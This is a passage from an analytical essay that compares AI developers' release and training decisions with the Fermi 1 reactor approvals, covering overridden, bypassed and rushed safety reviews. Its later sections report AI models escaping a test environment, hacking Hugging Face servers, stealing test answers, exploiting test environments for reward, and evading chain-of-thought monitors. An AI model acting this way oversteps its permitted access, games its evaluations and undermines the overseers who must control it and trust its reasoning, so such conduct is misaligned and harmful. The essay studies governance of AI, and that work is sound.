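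Several vetoes also block more safe projects, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 30 per cent of dangerous training runs and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe ones. If three such reviewers make their mistakes independently and each has a veto:

- dangerous runs that go ahead: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%
- safe runs that somebody blocks: 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 27.1%

Suppose that 5 of every 100 proposed runs are dangerous. With one reviewer, 1.5 dangerous runs go ahead on average and the company loses 9.5 safe ones. With three, about 0.1 dangerous runs go ahead, but the company loses about 26 safe ones. The two extra vetoes therefore stop about 1.4 more dangerous runs and 16 more safe ones. They are worth having if a dangerous run does more than about twelve times as much harm as losing a safe one.

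That test is easy to pass for the harms in OpenAI's framework, which start at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. Three vetoes would be much harder to justify for a minor product whose worst likely fault is a wrong answer that the company can correct the next day. The case for a veto is therefore strongest for steps that could cause severe harm and that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a very capable model.

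The calculation also assumes that the reviewers make different mistakes. If all three read the same safety case and it leaves out a danger, they may all miss it, and up to 30 per cent of dangerous runs would still go ahead. A colleague with the time and access to look for omissions could then do more good than another executive with a veto.

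## AI releases made against reviewers' advice, and releases held back

In March 2023, two Google employees who assessed the risks of new AI products advised the company not to release Bard, its first public chatbot, yet. Google released it that month. Of the AI launches publicly described in enough detail to judge, this one is closest to the AEC's vote on Fermi 1. In other disputed cases, a company skipped or rushed a review, or went ahead despite objections from people who had no formal role in the review. Developers have also delayed, narrowed or abandoned releases because of safety concerns.

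### GPT-2 and Meena

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. OpenAI at first published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text in bulk. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. The company had no separate safety board at the time, so its own researchers and leaders decided to hold the full model back, without any government order.

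Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who was involved in the GPT-2 release, later disputed the company's account of it. In March 2025, OpenAI published a description of its approach to safety that presented progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all mental work at least as well as a person, as continuous. The company attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an older belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage accused it of rewriting the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way", as Fortune (2025) reported. He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and learned from each one, which was the method the company now recommended. He also worried that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof onto anyone who raised a concern.

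Brundage's argument is more convincing. The lack of a disaster after the full release is weak evidence that the staged release was unnecessary, just as a few safe years at Fermi 1 were weak evidence that the reactor was safe. OpenAI had also watched people use the smaller models before it published the full one. The delay cost OpenAI little money, since it was not yet selling any models.

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but did not release it, because people at the company judged it too risky. Three people with knowledge of the process gave this account to The New York Times in 2023, in an investigation that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. It is unclear whether reviewers or executives made the decision. Google had little to gain from hurrying, because no rival had a popular chatbot at the time.

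### GPT-4 and the Bing chatbot

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the meantime it asked outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations tested whether GPT-4 could help with a cyberattack on military systems and was surprised by how detailed its instructions were. But she and other security testers found that its answers became considerably safer during the testing period, according to the Financial Times (2023). The testers still disagreed about how safe the model was.

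Another tester criticised the quality of OpenAI's GPT-4 review. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he recalled that only half of the roughly thirty participants were engaged and that most had little skill in writing prompts. OpenAI did carry out the review, and there is no sign that it released GPT-4 despite a formal recommendation not to.

Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI's AGI readiness team in 2021 and left the company in 2024, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the evaluation that the two companies' Deployment Safety Board was supposed to carry out. She was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, xAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that she did not think the model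 itself had posed a huge risk, but objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

Microsoft had given a different impression in February 2023, when a spokesperson told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Both accounts can be true, because although GPT-4 did not exist in 2020, Microsoft could have replaced the model behind the chatbot later. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, supports Campbell's account that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, first disclosed the test in The New York Times in June 2024.

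Microsoft bypassed the review before there was any advice to reject. Nobody has publicly identified who at Microsoft made the decision, or established whether that person knew the review was required. The motive was presumably to improve Bing, which trailed far behind Google's search engine. Better procedures might prevent a repeat if a product team simply forgot to ask, but they would do less to stop a manager who wanted to avoid the board.

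Testing a chatbot on a few users, as in India, can reveal its faults only if the company reads the complaints. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently encountered the chatbot, code-named Sydney, months before it became notorious for telling a New York Times columnist that it loved him. A Microsoft manager wrote online that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining", but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

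Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot to a limited number of users in February 2023, after warnings from its own employees and from OpenAI. About ten months before Bard's release, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had warned in several documents that the technology behind the planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

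Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate. But five current and former employees told The New York Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce its rules on responsible AI. The company moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups in October 2022 and laid off the rest in mid-March 2023, after the launch.

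The warnings do not make the Bing launch an override of reviewers' advice. The employees expressed worries about the technology, and OpenAI was advising a business partner. No public evidence shows that the joint safety board, or anyone else with a formal role in the review, recommended against the launch or withheld assurance.

### Google's review of Bard

Google abandoned its caution after the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met executives on the company's Advanced Technology Review Council and told them that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release AI products. Jen Gennai, the director of the Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting and described it to her staff. In a recording that The New York Times reviewed, she summed up Walker's message as "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in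 line."

Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reported that Gennai told her group in a December meeting that it might have to compromise. Google scored products in several categories before release. Engineers still had to reach 100 per cent on child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Lowering a pass mark so that products can launch sooner is a reinterpretation, though it is unclear whether Google applied a lower pass mark to Bard.

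Employees who tried Bard before its release found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and its advice on scuba diving could kill. In February one of them wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the note, and many agreed. These dissenters had no formal part in the decision.

The two reviewers had a formal role because they belonged to Gennai's group and were submitting its risk evaluation. They recommended blocking the release because they thought Bard was not ready, even with its safeguards. According to two people who spoke to The New York Times, Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

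Gennai disputed this account. She told The New York Times that Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". In her statement to Bloomberg, she said she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who had approved "a limited experimental launch" with better guardrails and disclaimers.

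Both news organisations relied on anonymous sources, who may have been the same people, so the reports' agreement is not strong confirmation. Gennai's reply is better evidence, because she would have had little need to explain that reviewers were not supposed to advise on the launch unless these reviewers had done so. She also agreed that she had changed their document. The remaining dispute is whether her changes made the risks look smaller.

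If Gennai was right about the rules, the reviewers had gone beyond their role. The AEC also hadn't let its experts decide whether to build a reactor. But in 1956 the commissioners had the Safeguards Committee's letter, and the committee's chairman came to their meeting to answer questions. If the anonymous accounts are accurate, the senior leaders at Google received an analysis without its authors' main conclusion, so they may not have known they were going against anyone's advice.

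On the available evidence, the Bard launch was an override. It also involved a reinterpretation if Google's ordinary rules let reviewers recommend against a launch and the company stopped them from doing so by calling Bard an experiment. The word "experiment", like "conditional" in the press release about PRDC's permit, could make the decision seem smaller. Both descriptions were partly true, since PRDC could not run its reactor yet and Google did not offer Bard to everyone at once.

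The override may have been reasonable. Google could change Bard or withdraw it, and some employees thought it was safer than competing chatbots. A reactor accident near Detroit would have been far worse, and much harder to reverse, than most of the harm the reviewers feared. Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said responsible AI remained a top priority. But Google had kept Meena from the public three years earlier, when it faced much less competition. Improvements in its safeguards since then may explain part of the difference, and the employees' accounts of the "code red" suggest that competition explains much of the rest.

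### The board review of GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023. Before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, discussed whether a new model needed to go to the Deployment Safety Board. In a video deposition shown in court in May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided it did not. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman's statement was true, she said it was not. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI board member, identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo in her own testimony, according to a trial report on the website Sarkari Forms. Hagey's book had already reported Altman's claim in 2025.

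According to AI Directory, Murati made sure the safety board reviewed the model anyway. The model might have skipped that review if she had accepted what she heard.

Murati is a fairly credible witness on this point. She now runs a rival AI company, so she has an interest in how people see Altman. But she testified under oath that in 2023 she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to explain his dismissal more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony is stronger evidence that the statement was false than that Altman knew it was, since he could have misunderstood the lawyers.

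There was also a reasonable argument for skipping the review, since the safety board had already examined GPT-4 and a cheaper version of the same model might not add dangerous abilities. But a chief executive who wants to launch the new version is poorly placed to judge whether it does, and OpenAI's later framework leaves such cases to its Safety Advisory Group.

In response to the lawsuit as a whole, OpenAI said Musk mainly wanted to undermine a competitor, Bloomberg Government reported in *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury rejected Musk's claims later in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a profit-making company, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled Murati about the safety board.

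Directors had complained about missing information before. According to Hagey, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. It is unclear whether OpenAI released the other two without approval. Altman had also not told the directors about the Indian test, an omission that TechCrunch listed among the reasons they dismissed him in November 2023.

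They had not known about the launch of ChatGPT either. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but Toner and McCauley agree with her on this point. The launch was a bypass only if OpenAI's rules required the directors to review it, and nobody has shown that they did. Still, the lack of notice made it harder for the directors to oversee the people making such decisions.

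Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who became directors after the dismissal, defended Altman. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale that had rejected the idea that any safety concern required replacing him, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. That conclusion is compatible with the testimony, because a company can skip or nearly skip a review of a fairly harmless model without creating a danger serious enough to justify dismissing its chief executive. Campbell had made a similar distinction when she said she was worried about the precedent.

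### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 had its first big test in spring 2024, with GPT-4o. The company's leaders had set a launch date in May, and OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the safety testing began, according to The Washington Post. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the new tests for catastrophic risks to meet that date. The testers finished in one week, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

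A member of OpenAI's Preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and had arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to study the results. Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue safety work on them.

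In April, the team had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible, because executives have a strong reason to explain away bad test results that would force them to cancel a launch. With the earlier version ready, OpenAI could act on a bad result and still launch on time.

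But the plan would help only if the tests found the problem in time. An invented example shows how much a short test can miss. Suppose a model gives a seriously dangerous answer to one in every 10,000 test prompts, and the testers try 2,000 prompts a day. The chance that they never see such an answer is:

- after 5 days (10,000 prompts): 0.9999^10,000 = about 37%
- after 30 days (60,000 prompts): 0.9999^60,000 = about 0.25%

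The shorter test is about 150 times as likely to miss the danger. This calculation treats the prompts as independent attempts of equal value, but a skilled tester improves with practice, which would make the extra weeks even more valuable. Testers can also finish a planned list of tests without having time to follow up anything odd. Harvey Brooks of the Safeguards Committee gave a similar warning in 1956 about surprises that the designers had not anticipated.

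OpenAI explained in a safety update eight days after the launch that more than seventy outside experts had also helped to assess GPT-4o, and that their work drew on earlier versions of the model. The testing as a whole therefore took longer than a week, but OpenAI had one week for the tests that the framework required on the model it was about to release.

OpenAI compressed its review of GPT-4o, but there is no evidence that the Safety Advisory Group opposed the launch, and the testers had expected the model to pass. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, and the Preparedness representative recalled his team's conclusion as "Let's not do it again." Less than a year later, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers days instead of the months it had once allowed.

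### An update withdrawn and two releases narrowed or delayed

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company then disclosed that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. It admitted that this was the wrong decision.

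The testers' unease was a much weaker warning than the recommendation to block Bard, so OpenAI overrode them only in a very loose sense. But the case shows how a company can set advice aside without pressure from a launch date or a rival. OpenAI had numbers for how much people liked the update but no test for flattery. The testers had only an impression, which is hard to weigh against a number, even though much of an expert tester's value is in noticing what the tests miss.

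Microsoft had planned to offer Grok 4, a model made by xAI, to customers of its Azure cloud service. In August 2025, after testers reported what The Verge's sources called "ugly" safety findings, it instead gave only selected customers access, in a private preview, according to Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*.

The decision hurt Microsoft less than it would have hurt xAI, since Azure offered many other models. It also protected fewer people, because xAI had already released Grok 4 to the public. Microsoft had moved faster earlier in the year, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, sped up the testing and release of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

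OpenAI delayed the release of Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company was also working to strengthen its security after recent incidents. The day before the announcement, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester had written to OpenAI and Anthropic to demand information about their security practices. OpenAI attributed the delay to its own tests and security work, though political attention may have made it easier to justify inside the company. The delay was short, since OpenAI was satisfied with its safeguards by 1 September.

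### The cases side by side

The table puts the same five questions to these releases as to Fermi 1.

| Release | Did formal reviewers object? | Who decided | Competing aim | How outsiders learned | What followed | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | No separate reviewers | OpenAI | Open publication of research | OpenAI announced it | Full release in November | Held back by the company |
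| Meena, 2020 | Unclear | Google | Little commercial pressure | Leaks | Google never released it | Held back by the company |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | No review yet | Microsoft | Improving Bing | A former employee in 2024, then testimony | Directors cited it against Altman | Bypass |
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | None known, though employees and OpenAI warned | Microsoft | Competing with Google | Leaks | Microsoft laid off the rest of an ethics team | Dissent only |
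| GPT-4, March 2023 | None known, though testers found faults | OpenAI | Launching its newest model | Testers' accounts | OpenAI had corrected some faults before release | None |
| Bard, March 2023 | Yes, two reviewers | Senior leaders, after Gennai edited the evaluation | Catching up with ChatGPT | Leaks within weeks | A limited "experiment" | Override, perhaps with reinterpretation |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | None known | Murati insisted on the review | Presumably a faster launch | A book in 2025, then testimony | The review took place | Bypass averted |
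| GPT-4o, May 2024 | None known | OpenAI's leaders | The launch date | Leaks after two months | A promise of more time | Compressed review |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers were uneasy | OpenAI | Users liked it | OpenAI disclosed it | OpenAI withdrew it | Override only in a loose sense |
| Grok 4 on Azure, 2025 | Testers reported serious faults | Microsoft | Offering customers a new model | Press reports | A private preview | Narrowed after reviewers' findings |
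| Astra, August 2026 | Tests could not rule out "Critical" ability | OpenAI | Launching its newest model | OpenAI announced it | A delay of some weeks | Held back by the company |

No company in these cases released a model after its formal reviewers had advised that it might help someone kill large numbers of people. Bard's reviewers were worried about false and dangerous statements, emotional harm and harassment. The people who complained about GPT-4 in India and about GPT-4o mostly thought the models were safe enough but the process had failed. Astra is a better comparison with Fermi 1, where the experts could not rule out a disaster. Astra's testers could not rule one out either in August 2026, and OpenAI delayed the model.

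### What the known cases leave out

Counting the rows in this table would not show whether developers usually follow or ignore their reviewers' advice, because outsiders are much more likely to hear about some kinds of case than others.

Suppose, as an invented example, that developers make 100 releases. In 75 the reviewers have no objection. In 20 they object and the company delays or changes the product, and in 5 they object and the company goes ahead. The company therefore overrides 5 of 25 objections, or 20 per cent. Now suppose that someone leaks 40 per cent of the overrides, because the reviewers are angry, but only 5 per cent of the cases in which the company took their advice:

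- overrides that outsiders hear about: 5 × 0.40 = 2
- accepted objections that outsiders hear about: 20 × 0.05 = 1

Outsiders would see the company override two of three objections and might conclude that it rejects safety advice 67 per cent of the time. The companies in the example behave no worse than before, so only the leaks have changed how they appear.

The bias can also make overrides look rarer than they are, because developers can have reasons to publicise delays. A delay can make a developer look responsible and advertise how powerful its new model is. If companies announced half of the accepted objections, outsiders would hear about ten of them and two overrides, and would estimate the override rate at 17 per cent, slightly below the true rate. OpenAI itself announced the delays of GPT-2 and Astra, while the caution over Meena became known only because insiders talked.

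Launches that bypass review may be the hardest to find, because the reviewers may never hear of them. When a company releases something against a reviewer's advice, the reviewer knows and usually has a document to prove it. A compressed review is also easier to notice, since the testers know how many days they had.

The sample also contains far more about OpenAI than about any other developer. One reason is Musk's lawsuit, which made former directors and executives answer questions under oath about events in 2022 and 2023. No comparable trial has examined how Google, Meta or xAI approved their models in those years. OpenAI has also lost many safety employees who were willing to speak publicly. Its greater number of entries is therefore poor evidence that it treats reviewers worse than other developers do. Campbell, who criticised OpenAI's handling of the Indian test, still thought its approach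 to safety was better than xAI's, though she agreed this was speculation.

Late disclosure also distorts the record. The public learned of the Indian test in 2024 and of the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo in 2025, both more than a year after the event. If similar incidents occurred in late 2025 and 2026, many could still be secret, so a recent year with few known cases may only look better than 2023.

The known cases show that large developers, including those with written rules, can override reviewers, bypass them or rush their reviews. Estimating how often this happens would require a record of every review, including the uneventful ones. From September 1957 the AEC had to publish such a record for power and test reactors, so anyone could count how often the Commission had gone against its Safeguards Committee. An AI developer could provide the same information by publishing, with each release,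 whether its reviewers had recommended it and how long they had to decide.

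## Disputes over limits on AI training and internal use

There seems to be no publicly documented case in which a developer's safety staff formally advised against a training run and management went ahead anyway. OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount about its training decisions in the summer of 2026, but nothing it disclosed amounts to such a case.

This is weak evidence that it has never happened. A release brings in customers and outside testers who may notice a problem, but a training run can start and finish without anyone outside the company knowing. Reviewers also had few formal opportunities to object. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group mainly made recommendations about deployments, although OpenAI could choose a point during development for review if it forecast a severe risk. OpenAI did not propose vetoes over training runs until September 2026. Before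 then, a researcher who thought a run was too dangerous would usually have been expressing personal dissent, not giving formal advice that management could override.

The nearest known disputes are about whether OpenAI kept to limits it had written for itself.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed clause

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "High" capability threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards against misalignment that the Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Misalignment means a model acting against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work.

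The rule is in a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" as a requirement for "large-scale internal deployment", and points to Appendix C.2 for examples. That entry has no condition, but the risk column describes models that could get past OpenAI's own technical restrictions, and that description begins, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

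OpenAI also applied the condition in the risk column to the safeguard. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, so it concluded that the model did not need the safeguards. It conceded the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

OpenAI's reading has some merit. The safeguards in each row address the risks listed beside them, and only one risk in this row comes from the model itself rather than a human attacker. The description of that risk mentions autonomy.

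But this reading fits poorly with the rest of the framework. Appendix C.2 lists several ways to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, including tests showing that it cannot act autonomously. A lack of autonomy was therefore one way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI would hardly have needed to list it if models without autonomy were already exempt. A second table also suggests a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any category, so the cyber rule would add little if it covered only autonomous models. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written before the dispute, described cyber as "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment" and did not mention autonomy as a condition.

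The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one. It would have required OpenAI to argue in a Safeguards Report that the model lacked autonomy, and the Safety Advisory Group to find that argument good enough. On OpenAI's reading, the company only had to believe that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

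The accusation also has a weakness, because the public complaint was mostly about the launch, while the clause covers large-scale *internal* deployment. OpenAI would have broken the clause by running the model widely among its own staff, not by selling it to customers. A company that makes a coding model probably does use it widely itself.

This was a reinterpretation rather than an override, because OpenAI said that the Safety Advisory Group agreed with it about the model's autonomy. The company could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the clause before the release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks but lets them change them. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law demands so little. The state's Attorney General would not confirm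 or deny an investigation.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an internal test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. The models were taking a cybersecurity test and stole the answers. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

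Several outside experts thought that the models had reached "Critical", the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

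Johnston said that "a plain reading" put the models over the threshold, because they had worked on their own over a weekend, tried several approaches and combined previously unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, agreed that the unreleased model seemed to qualify. Both spoke to Nolan (2026) for *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

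Johnston also saw a possible defence, because it was unclear whether the flaws covered "all severity levels". That defence applies only to the first condition, since the second does not mention severity. Applying the second still requires judging whether the attack was new and the target well defended. The breach was a strong reason to suspect that the models were Critical, but one attack could not establish what they could do to "many" systems.

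OpenAI did not answer the question when Fortune asked. In August it confirmed that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, and in September it said a different model was the first it had rated Critical. It had therefore not given either of the models that broke into Hugging Face that rating.

The breach also reopened the February dispute. The models reportedly worked independently for days, which looks like long-range autonomy. Even on OpenAI's reading, then, the clause now seemed to call for misalignment safeguards in any large-scale internal use. A single test might not count as large-scale use, but in that case the clause left out tests that could lead to a breach like this one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. OpenAI later concluded from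 further testing that the safeguards it then applied to customers' use would have prevented the breach.

### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI published a 37-page review on 26 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The review also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their own test environment. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

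The decision of 27 June is the closest known equivalent to rejecting advice to stop a run, but it was not an override. The alert came from software, and nobody is known to have advised the on-call staff to stop. It was their job to judge the alert, and they judged it wrongly. Fermi 1's operators were in a similar position in October 1966, when they restarted the reactor after months of odd temperature readings they had not managed to explain.

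Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers much of the attack but neither of the earlier warnings. The public therefore has a detailed outside account of what the models did, but must rely mainly on OpenAI's explanation of why its staff let the testing continue.

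### What a "Critical" rating required

In April 2025 OpenAI promised in its framework to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". At the time it had written detailed standards only for High models, and it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

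On a literal reading, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the new standards, even if it has not yet met them. A separate passage partly fills this gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. But OpenAI writes the standards itself and decides whether it has met them.

Astra, the model that tested the promise, was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra and listed stricter controls on the model's access to networks and tools. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet those controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay.

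After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer, while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the models behaved. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored. Many projects involving Astra were still on hold on 18 August.

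Whether this kept the promise depends on how strictly one reads it. OpenAI slowed development of Astra but did not halt it. In its defence, the duty to halt applied to a model that had reached the threshold, and in early August OpenAI had only failed to rule out that Astra had done so. It could also argue that the controls it announced that day were the missing standards. Both arguments are reasonable, but together they leave the promise with little force, because OpenAI may never have to halt if a suspicion does not require it and the company can write the standards before confirming the suspicion.

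A complete halt might not have been the safest course, since OpenAI needed to run Astra to find out how it behaved. The company also moved safety research into the more secure environments first. The better criticism is that OpenAI had more than a year to write the Critical standards and was still writing them when it needed them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the thresholds.

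OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, still under the 2025 framework. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, received the same rating.

### Who approved Astra, and why

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, briefly describes the sign-off. An internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The card does not name the person who made the decision or reproduce the recommendation, though nothing in it suggests that the leadership overrode the group.

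OpenAI published much more about the evidence. It based the Critical rating partly on laboratory tests in which its experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. The model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. Irregular, an outside security company, ran its own tests and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The evidence was somewhat mixed, and OpenAI chose the rating that required more safeguards. In February, when it had doubts about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, it had chosen the rating that required fewer.

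The case for release rested largely on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face breach, in which the models faced a very hard task surrounded by tempting targets. Without the safeguards that would apply to customers' use, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. At launch, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

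OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could control this text better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This made one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on less dependable. OpenAI judged that Astra's better behaviour mattered more. That may be right, but much of the evidence for better behaviour came from tests that a model might recognise as tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures did not establish that Astra was reliable in every setting.

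OpenAI also created a sign-off for internal use. Astra models now had to pass an alignment test before staff could use them, and then went through a period of restricted use before becoming more widely available as coding agents.

### Promises to pause

AI developers often promised in their early safety frameworks to stop development if safeguards were inadequate. METR compared three such policies and found that they set conditions for halting both development and release. Anthropic made the best-known promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, when it committed to pausing training whenever its models' abilities outran the safety measures the policy required. The May 2025 version still required a pause in some cases, for example if a model in training matched one that already needed stronger security and that security was not yet in place.

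In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause unilaterally. Version 3 of the policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and kept a narrower commitment to delay development when Anthropic had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

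That argument is strongest for dangers that any developer's model could create after release, such as help with a biological weapon. A pause by one company does little to reduce those dangers if a rival soon releases a similar model. The argument is weaker for accidents during training and testing. If OpenAI had stopped its tests in June, its models would not have broken into Hugging Face in July, whatever its competitors were doing.

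Such a change is a reinterpretation in the broad sense, because it removes a rule that might have forbidden a future step. Anthropic at least made the change openly, and critics could object to the new text before the company relied on it. OpenAI, by contrast, published its clarification of the cyber clause on the day it released the model in question.

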